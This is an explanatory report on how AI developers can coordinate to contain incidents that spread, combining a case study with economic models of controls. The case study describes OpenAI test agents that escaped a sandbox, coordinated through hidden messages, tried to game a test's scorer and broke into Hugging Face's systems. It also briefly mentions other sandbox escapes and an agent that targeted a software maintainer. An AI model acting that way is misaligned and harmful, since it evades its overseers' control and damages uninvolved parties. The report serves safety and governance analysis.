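# Coordination among AI developers on containing incidents that spread

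## What a spreading AI incident is and what containing it costs

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or acts outside what its developer authorised, during training, testing or use. Many incidents end inside the company where they began, but others reach firms, users or countries that did nothing to cause them. The danger of this happening is called a spreading risk. Containment means preventing an incident from starting at one party or spreading beyond it. It depends on controls, which are costly measures such as isolating test systems, monitoring what models do, or pausing their training. The developer that adopts a control pays for it, while part of the protection goes to everyone else, so coordination on controls is a problem both for governments and for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

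### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task on a computer with little human direction. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safety filters to see the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown flaws in a third-party product inside the sandbox, reached the internet on July 8, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

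The agent count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave no number in its own report, but it called METR's figure accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Redwood member of the team, Greenblatt (2026), estimates in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning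 and collaboration*, that GPT-5.6 Sol, whose production version was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5%.

No human told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI emphasizes their search for solutions stored at Hugging Face, while METR concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

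The sequence below combines OpenAI's accounts with the victim's own notice, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages and reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
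| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, repairs it, tells the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and resumes testing | OpenAI's responders and JFrog |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder that week but cannot identify it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes its notice and says it has gone to law enforcement | The public, except for the source |
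| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach has touched OpenAI's data | Neither company knows the source |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part | The public |

On July 17, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim, four days after OpenAI's own agents had finished breaking in. Hugging Face was publicly wondering whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model that had none. The main model responsible was instead an unreleased one at OpenAI, and only OpenAI could have known that.

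Even within OpenAI, the knowledge was not passed on. One team saw the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the server takeover on July 5 did not grasp that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

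OpenAI's case is the best documented, but it is not the only one. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### How one developer's incident reaches others

The plainest way an incident spreads is through direct technical harm. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account on a storage platform that OpenAI has not named, and took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to a statement reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack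 on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to the test. But Hugging Face had to clean up even though it had no say over OpenAI's sandbox. It closed the holes, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and kept staff working round the clock. Its users had a little of the work to do too, because it advised them to replace their access tokens.

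A second route is through suppliers and software that many firms share. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Any other organisation running an affected version had the same weakness until a patch arrived. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on July 6, and two days later agents were escaping through a different flaw in the same product. Hugging Face is also a shared supplier, and a tampered model or software package there could have reached anyone who downloaded it, so the company checked its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) and reported that they were clean.

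Testing contractors can also be a common point of failure when several developers hire the same one. If a contractor misconfigures a test environment that it uses for several clients, each client's work on its own sandbox doesn't help. The evidence that this mattered in 2026 is slight. In a post on a personal blog, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach relays OpenAI's statement that other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular, were separate from the July break-in.

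The remaining route is loss of public trust, or new regulation that falls on careful and careless developers alike. The evidence here is mostly questions raised by observers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise issues of liability and disclosure standards. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Axios treated the break-in as a reason to doubt the testing environments of AI companies in general, not only OpenAI's. These reactions don't measure a loss to any rival, but they show how quickly observers generalise from one developer to the rest. A developer that fears a backlash therefore has a reason both to prevent incidents and to keep quiet about them.

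### The controls and who pays for them

Isolation makes a test environment less useful even before it costs any money. Some of OpenAI's tests needed web browsing or software packages, so the company had set the strictness of its sandboxes task by task. After July it cut or removed outbound connections across its research clusters, moved untrusted code into stronger virtual machines and put independent network barriers around them. OpenAI alone spends the engineering hours and accepts slower or more awkward experiments, while Hugging Face and everyone else on the internet share the benefit.

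Monitoring takes computing power and people. OpenAI's main method is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. Such monitors already covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident happened. OpenAI now requires them for all tool-using reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tool-using evaluations of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. It calculates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps little if nobody acts on it, as happened on June 27. Under the new rules, responders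 to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Pausing is probably the most expensive control and the hardest to price. After the incident, OpenAI halted some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Even a full account of idle machines and redirected staff would omit the harm to a developer's competitive position when its rivals don't pause. Those rivals benefit from both the lower risk and the time to catch up.

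Telling others about an incident costs a developer almost no money, but it exposes the developer to legal and competitive risks. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it took a step toward identifying itself as the source of an intrusion that Hugging Face had already reported to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent, but OpenAI could not have counted on that response. Warning a rival also reveals what a developer's unreleased models can do and where its defences failed.

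The only dollar cost reported in the investigations of the July incident is for verification, an outsider's check that a promised control is in place and works. METR estimates that its team used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models over six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment. The estimate excludes staff time on both sides. The work produced an account of how the agents behaved, but testing OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also set the dates under study and could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its findings.

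A developer that skips all these expenses still enjoys some protection from the controls of those that do not. Economists call this free-riding.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

"Telling others" covers several activities that work differently, which the Frontier Model Forum separates in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief in May, two months before the break-in.

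In information sharing, participants continually exchange knowledge about dangers with one another, usually before anything has gone wrong. This depends on trust, and the Forum warns that participants hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing their competitive position. In incident reporting, a company notifies a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means stopping the event and repairing the damage, often within hours and with incomplete facts. OpenAI was engaged in incident response in July when it shut down the tests and, on July 20, exchanged evidence with Hugging Face. Its notice to JFrog about a software flaw was closer to information sharing.

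The Forum argues that a system built for one purpose serves the others badly. Sending reports to a government doesn't stop an incident unless someone has the staff and authority to act on them. Deadlines that assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. Companies will share less if joining an information-sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report.

Sources disagree about whether developers should have to report warning signs. The Forum would define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near-misses and other precursors to voluntary channels, arguing that a flood of minor reports would bury the serious ones. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite. For most types of incident, they say, only developers can see the hazard early, and developers have the least incentive to report it, which is a case for making reports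 mandatory. The July chronology supports Gomez and colleagues on the facts, since everything that could have warned Hugging Face before July 11 was inside OpenAI. A duty to report might still not have helped, because OpenAI's own leaders had not recognised what the company's staff had seen.

### When an incident calls for an international response

Gomez and colleagues also offer a procedure for deciding when an incident is too large for one country. It consists of eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

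1. whether AI was a cause of the event;
2. whether existing rules exclude the field, as they may for military uses;
3. whether the event belongs to a short list that calls for immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or loss of control by the developer;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor judges them together;
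5. what kind of harm has occurred, and whether it reaches one of the top two levels on a five-level scale;
6. whether containment requires countries to work together;
7. whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others;
8. whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The result is "escalate" (countries should coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard". Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents, some of them clusters of related events, and rated five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The sample is small, and they admit that other assessors might judge some of the incidents differently.

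The third criterion matters most for an event like the one in July, because it requires no confirmed harm. Judged by harm alone, the break-in would probably fall short of the top two levels. Judged as a loss of developer control, it looks like a case for escalation, because agents acted against another company for days without their developer knowing. One could argue that OpenAI could still switch the agents off and began doing so within hours of the alert on July 19. That would make the incident a near miss, which earns an alert. Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to an autonomous coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer after he rejected its work, even though they had filed the case under loss of control.

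Governments may reason differently. Schneier says that if the same model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The eight criteria do not include nationality, and Gomez and colleagues deliberately left out intent because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours.

### Three arrangements for deciding on controls

OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause unless responders can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. This rule can illustrate the main ways of deciding who must do what.

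When developers act alone, each chooses its own controls and can change them at will. OpenAI's rule is currently one such control. The company wrote it after its own incident, bears the interruptions it causes, and could relax it without asking anyone. A rival might have a stricter rule or none.

In a negotiated arrangement, several developers would agree to adopt the rule, with no authority to impose it. They would have to settle what counts as a severe alert, who may check that runs stop, and what happens to a member that lets one continue. States can make similar arrangements by treaty. Firms already have an agreement on a narrower subject, the Frontier Model Forum's of March 2025, under which members voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security.

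A framework with delegated details needs a higher body that can bind the parties, such as a legislature or regulator over companies, or a federal government over its states. The higher body sets the goals, minimum duties and penalties, and the parties choose the means. For example, it might require every frontier developer to halt a test promptly after a serious alert and warn anyone its agents may have reached, and fine those that don't. Each developer would then decide which monitors to build, whom to page at night, and whether 30 minutes is the right limit for its own systems.

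## Theory: why agreements among the parties break down

A standard economic model of spreading risk comes from airline baggage. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) consider an airline that can screen its own passengers' bags but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. They cite Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988. The bag with the bomb started in Malta and reached the aircraft in London via Frankfurt, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it. A scanner is worth less to an airline that receives transferred bags because it does nothing about those that other airlines failed to check. Similarly, a frontier developer that isolates its own test systems is still exposed to agents that escape from a rival.

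### When a control pays for itself

In a model with two firms, each can suffer a loss L. The loss starts at the firm itself with probability p, or arrives from the other firm with probability q. A control that costs c prevents any loss from starting at the firm, which also protects the other firm, but it can't stop a loss that arrives from outside. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

If the other firm has the control, a firm either pays c for its own or expects to lose pL, so the control is worth buying if c < pL. If the other firm lacks the control, the firm's expected cost is c + qL with its own control and pL + (1−p)qL without it. The factor (1−p) appears because a loss arriving from the other firm only matters if the firm has not already suffered its own. The control is then worth buying only if c < p(1−q)L, which is harder to meet than c < pL.

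If L is 1,000 and p and q are both 0.1, the two limits are 100 and 90. The table gives one firm's expected cost at two prices for the control.

| This firm's choice | Other firm has the control | Other firm lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt, at a price of 95 | 95 | 195 |
| Adopt, at a price of 120 | 120 | 220 |
| Do without | 100 | 190 |

At a price of 95, there are two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both firms adopt the control and pay 95. In the other, neither adopts it and each expects to lose 190. A firm that thinks the other is more likely than not to adopt the control will adopt it too, so a believable announcement may be enough to get both firms to adopt it.

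If the control costs 120, an announcement achieves nothing, because a firm saves 20 by going without the control if the other adopts it and 30 if the other doesn't. So neither firm adopts it and each expects to lose 190, although both would be better off if they each paid the 120. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

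With two firms, assurance is enough only for prices between 90 and 100, a range of width pqL. The dilemma covers prices from 100 to 190, a range of width (1−p)qL. When p is very small, the first range is tiny compared with the second. Between two firms, declarations of good intent are therefore a weak remedy for rare, severe incidents.

The effect of adding more firms depends on how the loss spreads. A bomb in a suitcase can destroy only one aircraft, but a virus on one computer can infect every other machine on the network. Kunreuther and Heal find that in the network case, the benefit of protecting one's own machine shrinks toward zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Escaped AI agents look more like the virus, since copies can attack several companies at once. With ten firms and the same figures, assurance is enough when the price is between about 39 and 100, and the firms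 face the dilemma when it is between 100 and about 651.

Nobody has measured p, q or L for frontier developers, so these numbers only illustrate the incentives. Even without an agreement, a developer might tighten its controls after an incident because the incident raised its own estimate of p. A control that had looked too expensive may then be worth its cost. This could explain OpenAI's new monitoring rules after July 2026, but so could fear of regulators or customers.

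### Why full membership unravels

In a version with three firms, the price is still 120, and each firm without the control passes the loss to each of the others with probability 0.1.

| Firms with the control | Cost to each firm with it | Cost to each firm without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | none in this group | 360 |
| 2 | 220 | 100 | 540 |
| 1 | 310 | 190 | 690 |
| 0 | none in this group | 271 | 813 |

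Suppose firms A, B and C all agree to adopt the control. If C leaves, A and B each pay 220 by keeping their controls or 271 by dropping them, so they keep them. C can foresee this, so it leaves and cuts its cost from 120 to 100. A can't gain by leaving too. B would then have to pay 310 to keep its control alone, so it would drop the control, and A would pay 271 instead of 220.

The agreement therefore shrinks to two members and then holds, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. It saves 273 of the 453 that full membership would save, and most of the benefit goes to the firm that stayed out.

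A and B could try to keep C in the agreement by threatening to drop their own controls if it leaves. C would stay if it believed them. But carrying out the threat would leave A and B each worse off by 51, so C has no reason to believe them.

The same logic appears in work on environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study agreements that no third party can enforce. In the first, countries decide whether to sign. In the second, they deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach. In both, treaties improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource. According to *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a common version of the first kind of model supports at most three participants, however many countries there are.

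The gains shrink quickly, as an example with ten firms shows. At a price of 120, a self-enforcing agreement has three members. Each member has an expected cost of about 642, compared with about 522 for each of the seven outsiders and about 651 for every firm if there were no agreement. The agreement achieves only about 18% of the gain from full membership, and each member saves only about 9.

The number three depends on the simplest version of the theory. Harstad shows that larger coalitions become possible when members choose how long their agreement lasts. A coalition that is missing important members may prefer a short agreement, hoping to negotiate a bigger one soon. Short agreements are worse for everyone, for reasons explained below, so the prospect of one makes staying out less attractive. The remaining members might want to carry out this threat, unlike the threat to drop controls.

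### The freedom to stay out

The Coase theorem seems to offer a way around these problems. Its usual form is that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no further gain for them to share, whoever starts with the legal rights. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions for this result: complete property rights, enforceable contracts, costless bargaining, known preferences and rational parties. Under these conditions, the three firms should be able to agree on how to divide the 453 they could save by acting together.

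Dixit and Olson (1997) reply in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that each party first decides whether to bargain at all, and that those who do can bargain only among themselves. In a simple model of a public good (a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying), they find outcomes that range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient. Even very small bargaining costs eliminate the efficient outcome.

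In the ten-firm example, even small costs can prevent an agreement. Each of the three members gains just under 10 compared with having no agreement. If lawyers, meetings and technical staff cost each firm more than that, nobody joins, even though the ten firms together are forgoing more than 5,000. Anderlini and Felli (2001, *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*) add that the parties can't simply negotiate over who should bear such costs, because that negotiation has its own costs.

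Members could keep outsiders from enjoying some benefits of an agreement, for example by sharing warnings about newly discovered weaknesses only among themselves, but this may not be enough to get outsiders to join. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find that even with clear property rights and costless bargaining, some parties do better by staying away while others pay to create the benefit, and then negotiating for access.

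Hong and Lim (2016) found in an experiment that voluntary participation did less harm than Dixit and Olson's theory implies, particularly in larger groups.

Bargaining among developers also leaves out other companies that an incident can harm. Hugging Face suffered the July break-in but isn't one of the companies whose models were likely to cause it. Even an agreement that minimised the developers' combined losses would give too little weight to losses at companies that took no part in the bargaining.

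### What each side keeps to itself

So far, each firm has known what a control costs the others. Suppose instead that B doesn't know A's cost. B already has the control and is considering paying A to adopt it, which would reduce B's expected loss by 100. The control would cost A between 100 and 200 but would also reduce A's own expected loss by 100, so A's net cost is between 0 and 100. Because B gains 100, adoption is worthwhile for the two firms together anywhere in that range.

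B doesn't know where in the range A's cost falls. If every value is equally likely, B's best offer is 50, which A rejects half the time. A higher offer would succeed more often, but it would cost B more than the extra successes are worth. A can't solve this by stating its true cost, because B knows that A gains by exaggerating.

A different way of bargaining might do better in this case, but the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the difficulty is more general. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when either might value the item more. No bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade between them if both take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider contributes money.

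Their proof requires that the parties be unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. In the example above, everybody knows that it is, and a fixed payment of 100 would always work, but B would gain nothing from it and so has no reason to propose it. Developers probably face the harder case, where there is uncertainty. A company may not know whether a rival's extra monitoring would prevent enough harm to justify delaying a model, and the rival has reasons to overstate the delay and understate the danger.

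### How long a deal should last

Parties that all know an agreement is worth having can still disagree over its terms. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit for serious alerts is a heavier burden on a developer that runs thousands of agents than on one that runs a few. Each developer would prefer a version that burdens its rivals more.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studied this problem among states. In his model, two states choose between two deals that are both better than none, but each state prefers a different one. Each can concede or hold out, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one concedes. After that, each has to enforce the deal by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats.

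Political scientists had generally argued that cooperation is easier when parties care about the future, because the threat of future punishment deters cheating. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but finds that it also makes states slower to reach one. Let r be the discount rate, the amount by which a state values next year's benefits less than this year's. If winning the better deal is worth x − y a year, it is worth (x − y)/r in total. A lower r raises that total and makes waiting matter less, so both states hold out longer.

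With k₁ and k₂ as the two states' annual costs of having no deal, the expected delay, if they do not settle at once, is

(x − y) / (r[1 + k₁ + k₂ − (x − y)]).

In one of Fearon's examples, x − y is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%, which gives an expected delay of one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay to two years. A fixed end date shortens the delay, because states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will soon run out.

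Fearon also considers states that do not know how much the others suffer from having no deal. Those that suffer least hold out longest, since delay is the only convincing proof of their strength. In his example of this case, the average wait for a deal is more than ten years at a 10% discount rate.

The result depends heavily on the parties having only two possible deals. If they can propose any compromise and know each other's positions, they settle immediately in standard models. If they don't know each other's positions, Fearon says, bargaining theory has no clear answer. Developers can vary an alert rule in many ways, such as the size of the AI model, the type of test or the length of the pause, which should make long deadlocks less likely than in Fearon's main model.

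A short agreement may avoid the haggling, but it can discourage investment. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2009) models countries that negotiate limits on emissions and separately invest in clean technology. A country that has already invested can reduce emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a larger share of the cuts. Countries foresee this and invest less before each round of talks, which economists call a hold-up problem. When agreements are short and there are many countries, everyone can end up worse off than with no agreement. Harstad cites the European Union's 2008 climate talks, where leaders seeking concessions argued that countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

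Whether renegotiation hurts early investors depends on the agreement that applies if the talks fail. Harstad finds that if countries start with a long and very ambitious agreement and then renegotiate it, the outcome can be fully efficient. The existing terms would hurt countries with poor technology most, so those countries have to accept a bad bargain. Countries expect this and invest in technology beforehand.

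Harstad's climate argument applies only partly to AI. In his model, countries can agree on emissions, which they can measure, but not on investments, which are hard to verify. Developers cannot measure the risk they impose, so they would probably negotiate over controls rather than the risk. The hold-up problem would then arise mainly if a company with good monitoring had to accept stricter duties because it could meet them easily. Such a company might also welcome strict common rules that cost its rivals more.

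Fearon argues that a long agreement gives the parties more reason to fight over its terms, but Harstad argues that a series of short ones discourages them from preparing for the next.

### Promises that nobody can check

A developer that promises a control and quietly drops it gets the benefit of the others' controls until somebody notices. In Fearon's model, this delay before detection makes cheating profitable. If the parties could detect and respond to a breach instantly, nobody would gain by cheating and there would be no enforcement problem.

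Controls can be hard to check even when a party reports on them. Harstad quotes a warning by the economists Golombek and Hoel that a country could do less research than it promised in an agreement and report other spending as research. A developer could similarly label ordinary engineering as safety work, and an outsider who saw its budget would not know whether its monitors work.

An incident also may not reveal who was responsible. Hugging Face could not trace its intruder in July, and a rival relying on public evidence would have known even less.

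Fearon thinks that parties don't bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. They may decline to negotiate, or they may sign something vague for political purposes. The serious negotiations that researchers study are therefore mostly ones where enforcement already looked possible. Many studies of real treaties report that negotiators worried little about cheating and argued mostly over terms, but he thinks this selection makes their evidence misleading. By the same reasoning, a vague pledge among AI developers might indicate that nobody expected to be able to check a precise one.

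Verification deals only with members that break their promises. In the three-firm example, C leaves openly and breaks no promise. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) therefore argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

### When safety costs a developer its lead

The baggage model leaves out competition, which can create a dilemma even when a control is cheap. Suppose a control costs 80, which is below both limits in the two-firm example, so each firm would adopt it whatever the other did. Now suppose that a firm with the control loses 40 worth of business to a rival without it. If the rival adopts the control, a firm's costs are 80 with it and 60 without it. If the rival doesn't, the firm's costs are 220 with it and 190 without it. Neither firm therefore adopts the control, although both would have done so without competition.

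Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed an extreme version of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

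Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The second team's expected payoff is then about s − D, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than D/e, so the leader can't choose a higher level than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the probability falls to 60%.

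More teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to the outcome than skill does. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that can't tell whether it is just behind has less reason to gamble on a small cut in safety. This complicates the case for openness, because sharing information that helps developers bargain over costs could also reveal how close the race is. Checks that show whether a control works without revealing what a new model can do would avoid some of that problem.

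The race model describes one contest with one prize, in which only the winner can cause harm. The July break-in hit a bystander, and the competition continued afterwards, so the baggage model fits that event better. The race model is more useful for understanding why developers are reluctant to pause.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), take a less extreme view of the same competition. They argue that it can lead companies to underinvest in safety, but that companies can change the incentives. They name five factors that favour cooperation, and four of them correspond directly to entries in the two-firm table at a price of 120:

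- high trust, meaning confidence that the other firm will cooperate;
- shared upside, a good result when both cooperate (the cost of 120 each);
- low exposure, a limited loss for a firm that cooperates alone (220);
- low advantage, a limited gain for a firm that exploits the other's cooperation (its cost of 100);
- shared downside, a bad result when neither cooperates (190 each).

High trust can lead both firms to adopt the control if it costs 95. If it costs 120, trust has no effect, because a firm that is certain of the other's cooperation still saves 20 by going without the control. Cooperation then requires a cheaper control or less profitable free-riding. Askell and colleagues suggest, among other measures, joint work on technical problems and greater openness to oversight. Joint work could make a control cheaper, and oversight could shorten the time that a company profits from a broken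 promise.

### When cooperation can still hold

The pessimistic results all have exceptions, and the most promising one applies when a control becomes worth its cost once enough other firms have it. In an example with ten firms and a control that costs 60, no firm will adopt it alone, but once five commit, a sixth finds it worthwhile, then a seventh, until all ten have it. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther use a general version of the baggage model and call the smallest group that can start this process the minimum critical coalition. They show that getting this group to adopt is also the cheapest way to get every firm to adopt. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) show that adoption can also cascade from one firm to the next when firms differ.

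Adoption by some firms can tip the rest into adopting a control only if it costs each remaining firm less than pL, the firm's own expected loss. If the control costs 120, the last firm prefers not to adopt it even when the other nine have. Isolating a test system might meet the condition, since an escaped agent can damage its own developer first. A long pause in training probably would not, if most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people.

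Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain agreements on more expensive controls. Suppose two firms face the price of 120 every year, and each keeps its control until it discovers that the other has cheated. Secretly dropping the control saves a firm 20 a year until discovery, then costs it an extra 70 a year because both firms go without. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the discount rate is below 3.5 times the yearly chance of discovery. If the only evidence is an incident at the cheating firm, that chance is 10% a year, so the discount rate must be below 35%, a condition most businesses would easily meet.

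But if a developer thinks the race has an even chance of ending each year, it discounts the future at 100% a year, and cooperation holds only if inspectors have at least about a 29% chance each year of catching a breach. Adding a third firm brings back the problem of C, which can leave openly because A and B would rather continue than punish everyone. Repetition sustains cooperation best among a few parties that expect to keep dealing with each other, can detect breaches, and have punishments they would carry out.

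Side payments could also bring C back. Its return would cut A's and B's costs from 220 to 120 each, and C needs a little over 20 to make joining worthwhile, so any payment between 20 and 200 leaves all three better off. Okada studies how voluntary bargaining might reach an efficient result through contracts with side payments that the parties reopen whenever some of them have stayed out. But if outsiders can expect payment, A and B have reason to stay out too. The payers also need to know roughly what C's control costs and be able to check that C keeps it running.

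Members can instead penalize firms that stay outside. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening, with members refusing bags from any airline that doesn't comply. In the three-firm example, C would rejoin if it lost more than 20 from being excluded. AI developers could look for something similarly valuable to withhold, such as shared warnings or access to jointly funded testing. The threat to exclude has to be credible, though, and members that earn money from dealing with C will be tempted to make exceptions. Barrett questions whether strong trade restrictions in climate treaties would be credible or legitimate. For companies, a joint refusal to deal with a competitor may also violate antitrust law.

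## Theory and simulation: what changes when a higher body sets the framework

In the three-firm example, A and B can't punish C for leaving the agreement without risking harm to themselves. A legislature or regulator can fine C whether or not C signed it, and usually loses much less by doing so.

### A penalty that applies to everyone

The control still costs 120, and how much a firm saves by skipping it depends on how many of its rivals also skip it.

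| Rivals without the control | Cost with the control | Cost without it | Saving from going without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 220 | 190 | 30 |
| 2 | 310 | 271 | 39 |

If a penalty is certain to be applied and exceeds 39, the control is each firm's cheapest choice whatever the others do, so no firm has to trust its rivals. A smaller penalty is less reliable. At 25, each firm keeps the control only if it expects both rivals to keep theirs. If it expects even one of them to go without, doing the same saves it at least 30 and costs only the 25 penalty.

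Making C adopt the control saves A and B 100 each and costs C an extra 20. So C has a reason to lobby against the framework, and A and B have a stronger reason to ask for it.

Few penalties are certain. If inspectors find one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 156 for the expected penalty to exceed 39. If only an incident can reveal a missing control, the chance of discovery is 10% a year and the fine has to exceed 390. If investigators can also trace only half of all incidents to their source, the fine has to exceed 780. In theory, a larger fine can always make up for poor detection, but a company can't pay more than it has, and a court may hesitate to impose an enormous fine for a violation that hurt nobody.

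In the example, any fine above 39 that is certain to be imposed gets all three firms to adopt the control. Economists would usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, which here is the 162 to 200 that a firm without the control adds to the combined expected losses of the other two. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, considers such taxes less practical when the polluters are spread over several jurisdictions, because the central government would have to set different rates for different sources. The regulator in the example doesn't need different rates, and it can misjudge the harm by a wide margin as long as the fine stays above 39.

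The higher body has less room for error about the control itself. If the control cost 280, the three firms would pay 840 in total to comply, more than the 813 they lose with no controls. A large enough penalty would still make them comply, as it would with a good rule.

### What delegation gains and what it risks

Suppose the higher body prescribes a single method that costs each firm 150, which raises the total to 450. The penalty must also rise, because firms save more by evading a more expensive duty. It must exceed 69 if it is certain, or 276 if inspectors find one violation in four. If each firm can instead choose its own method, and finds one that works equally well for 120, the total is 360.

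The saving of 90 comes from what the firms know about their own systems. For example, a law that banned internet access from every test would rule out any OpenAI test that needs web browsing. A law that required developers to keep their agents out of other people's systems would let OpenAI look for the cheapest way to do so. The higher body can't easily collect this knowledge, since firms have as much reason to exaggerate their costs to a regulator as to each other. Prescribing a method also carries a risk that the totals leave out, because every firm would share any flaw in the method.

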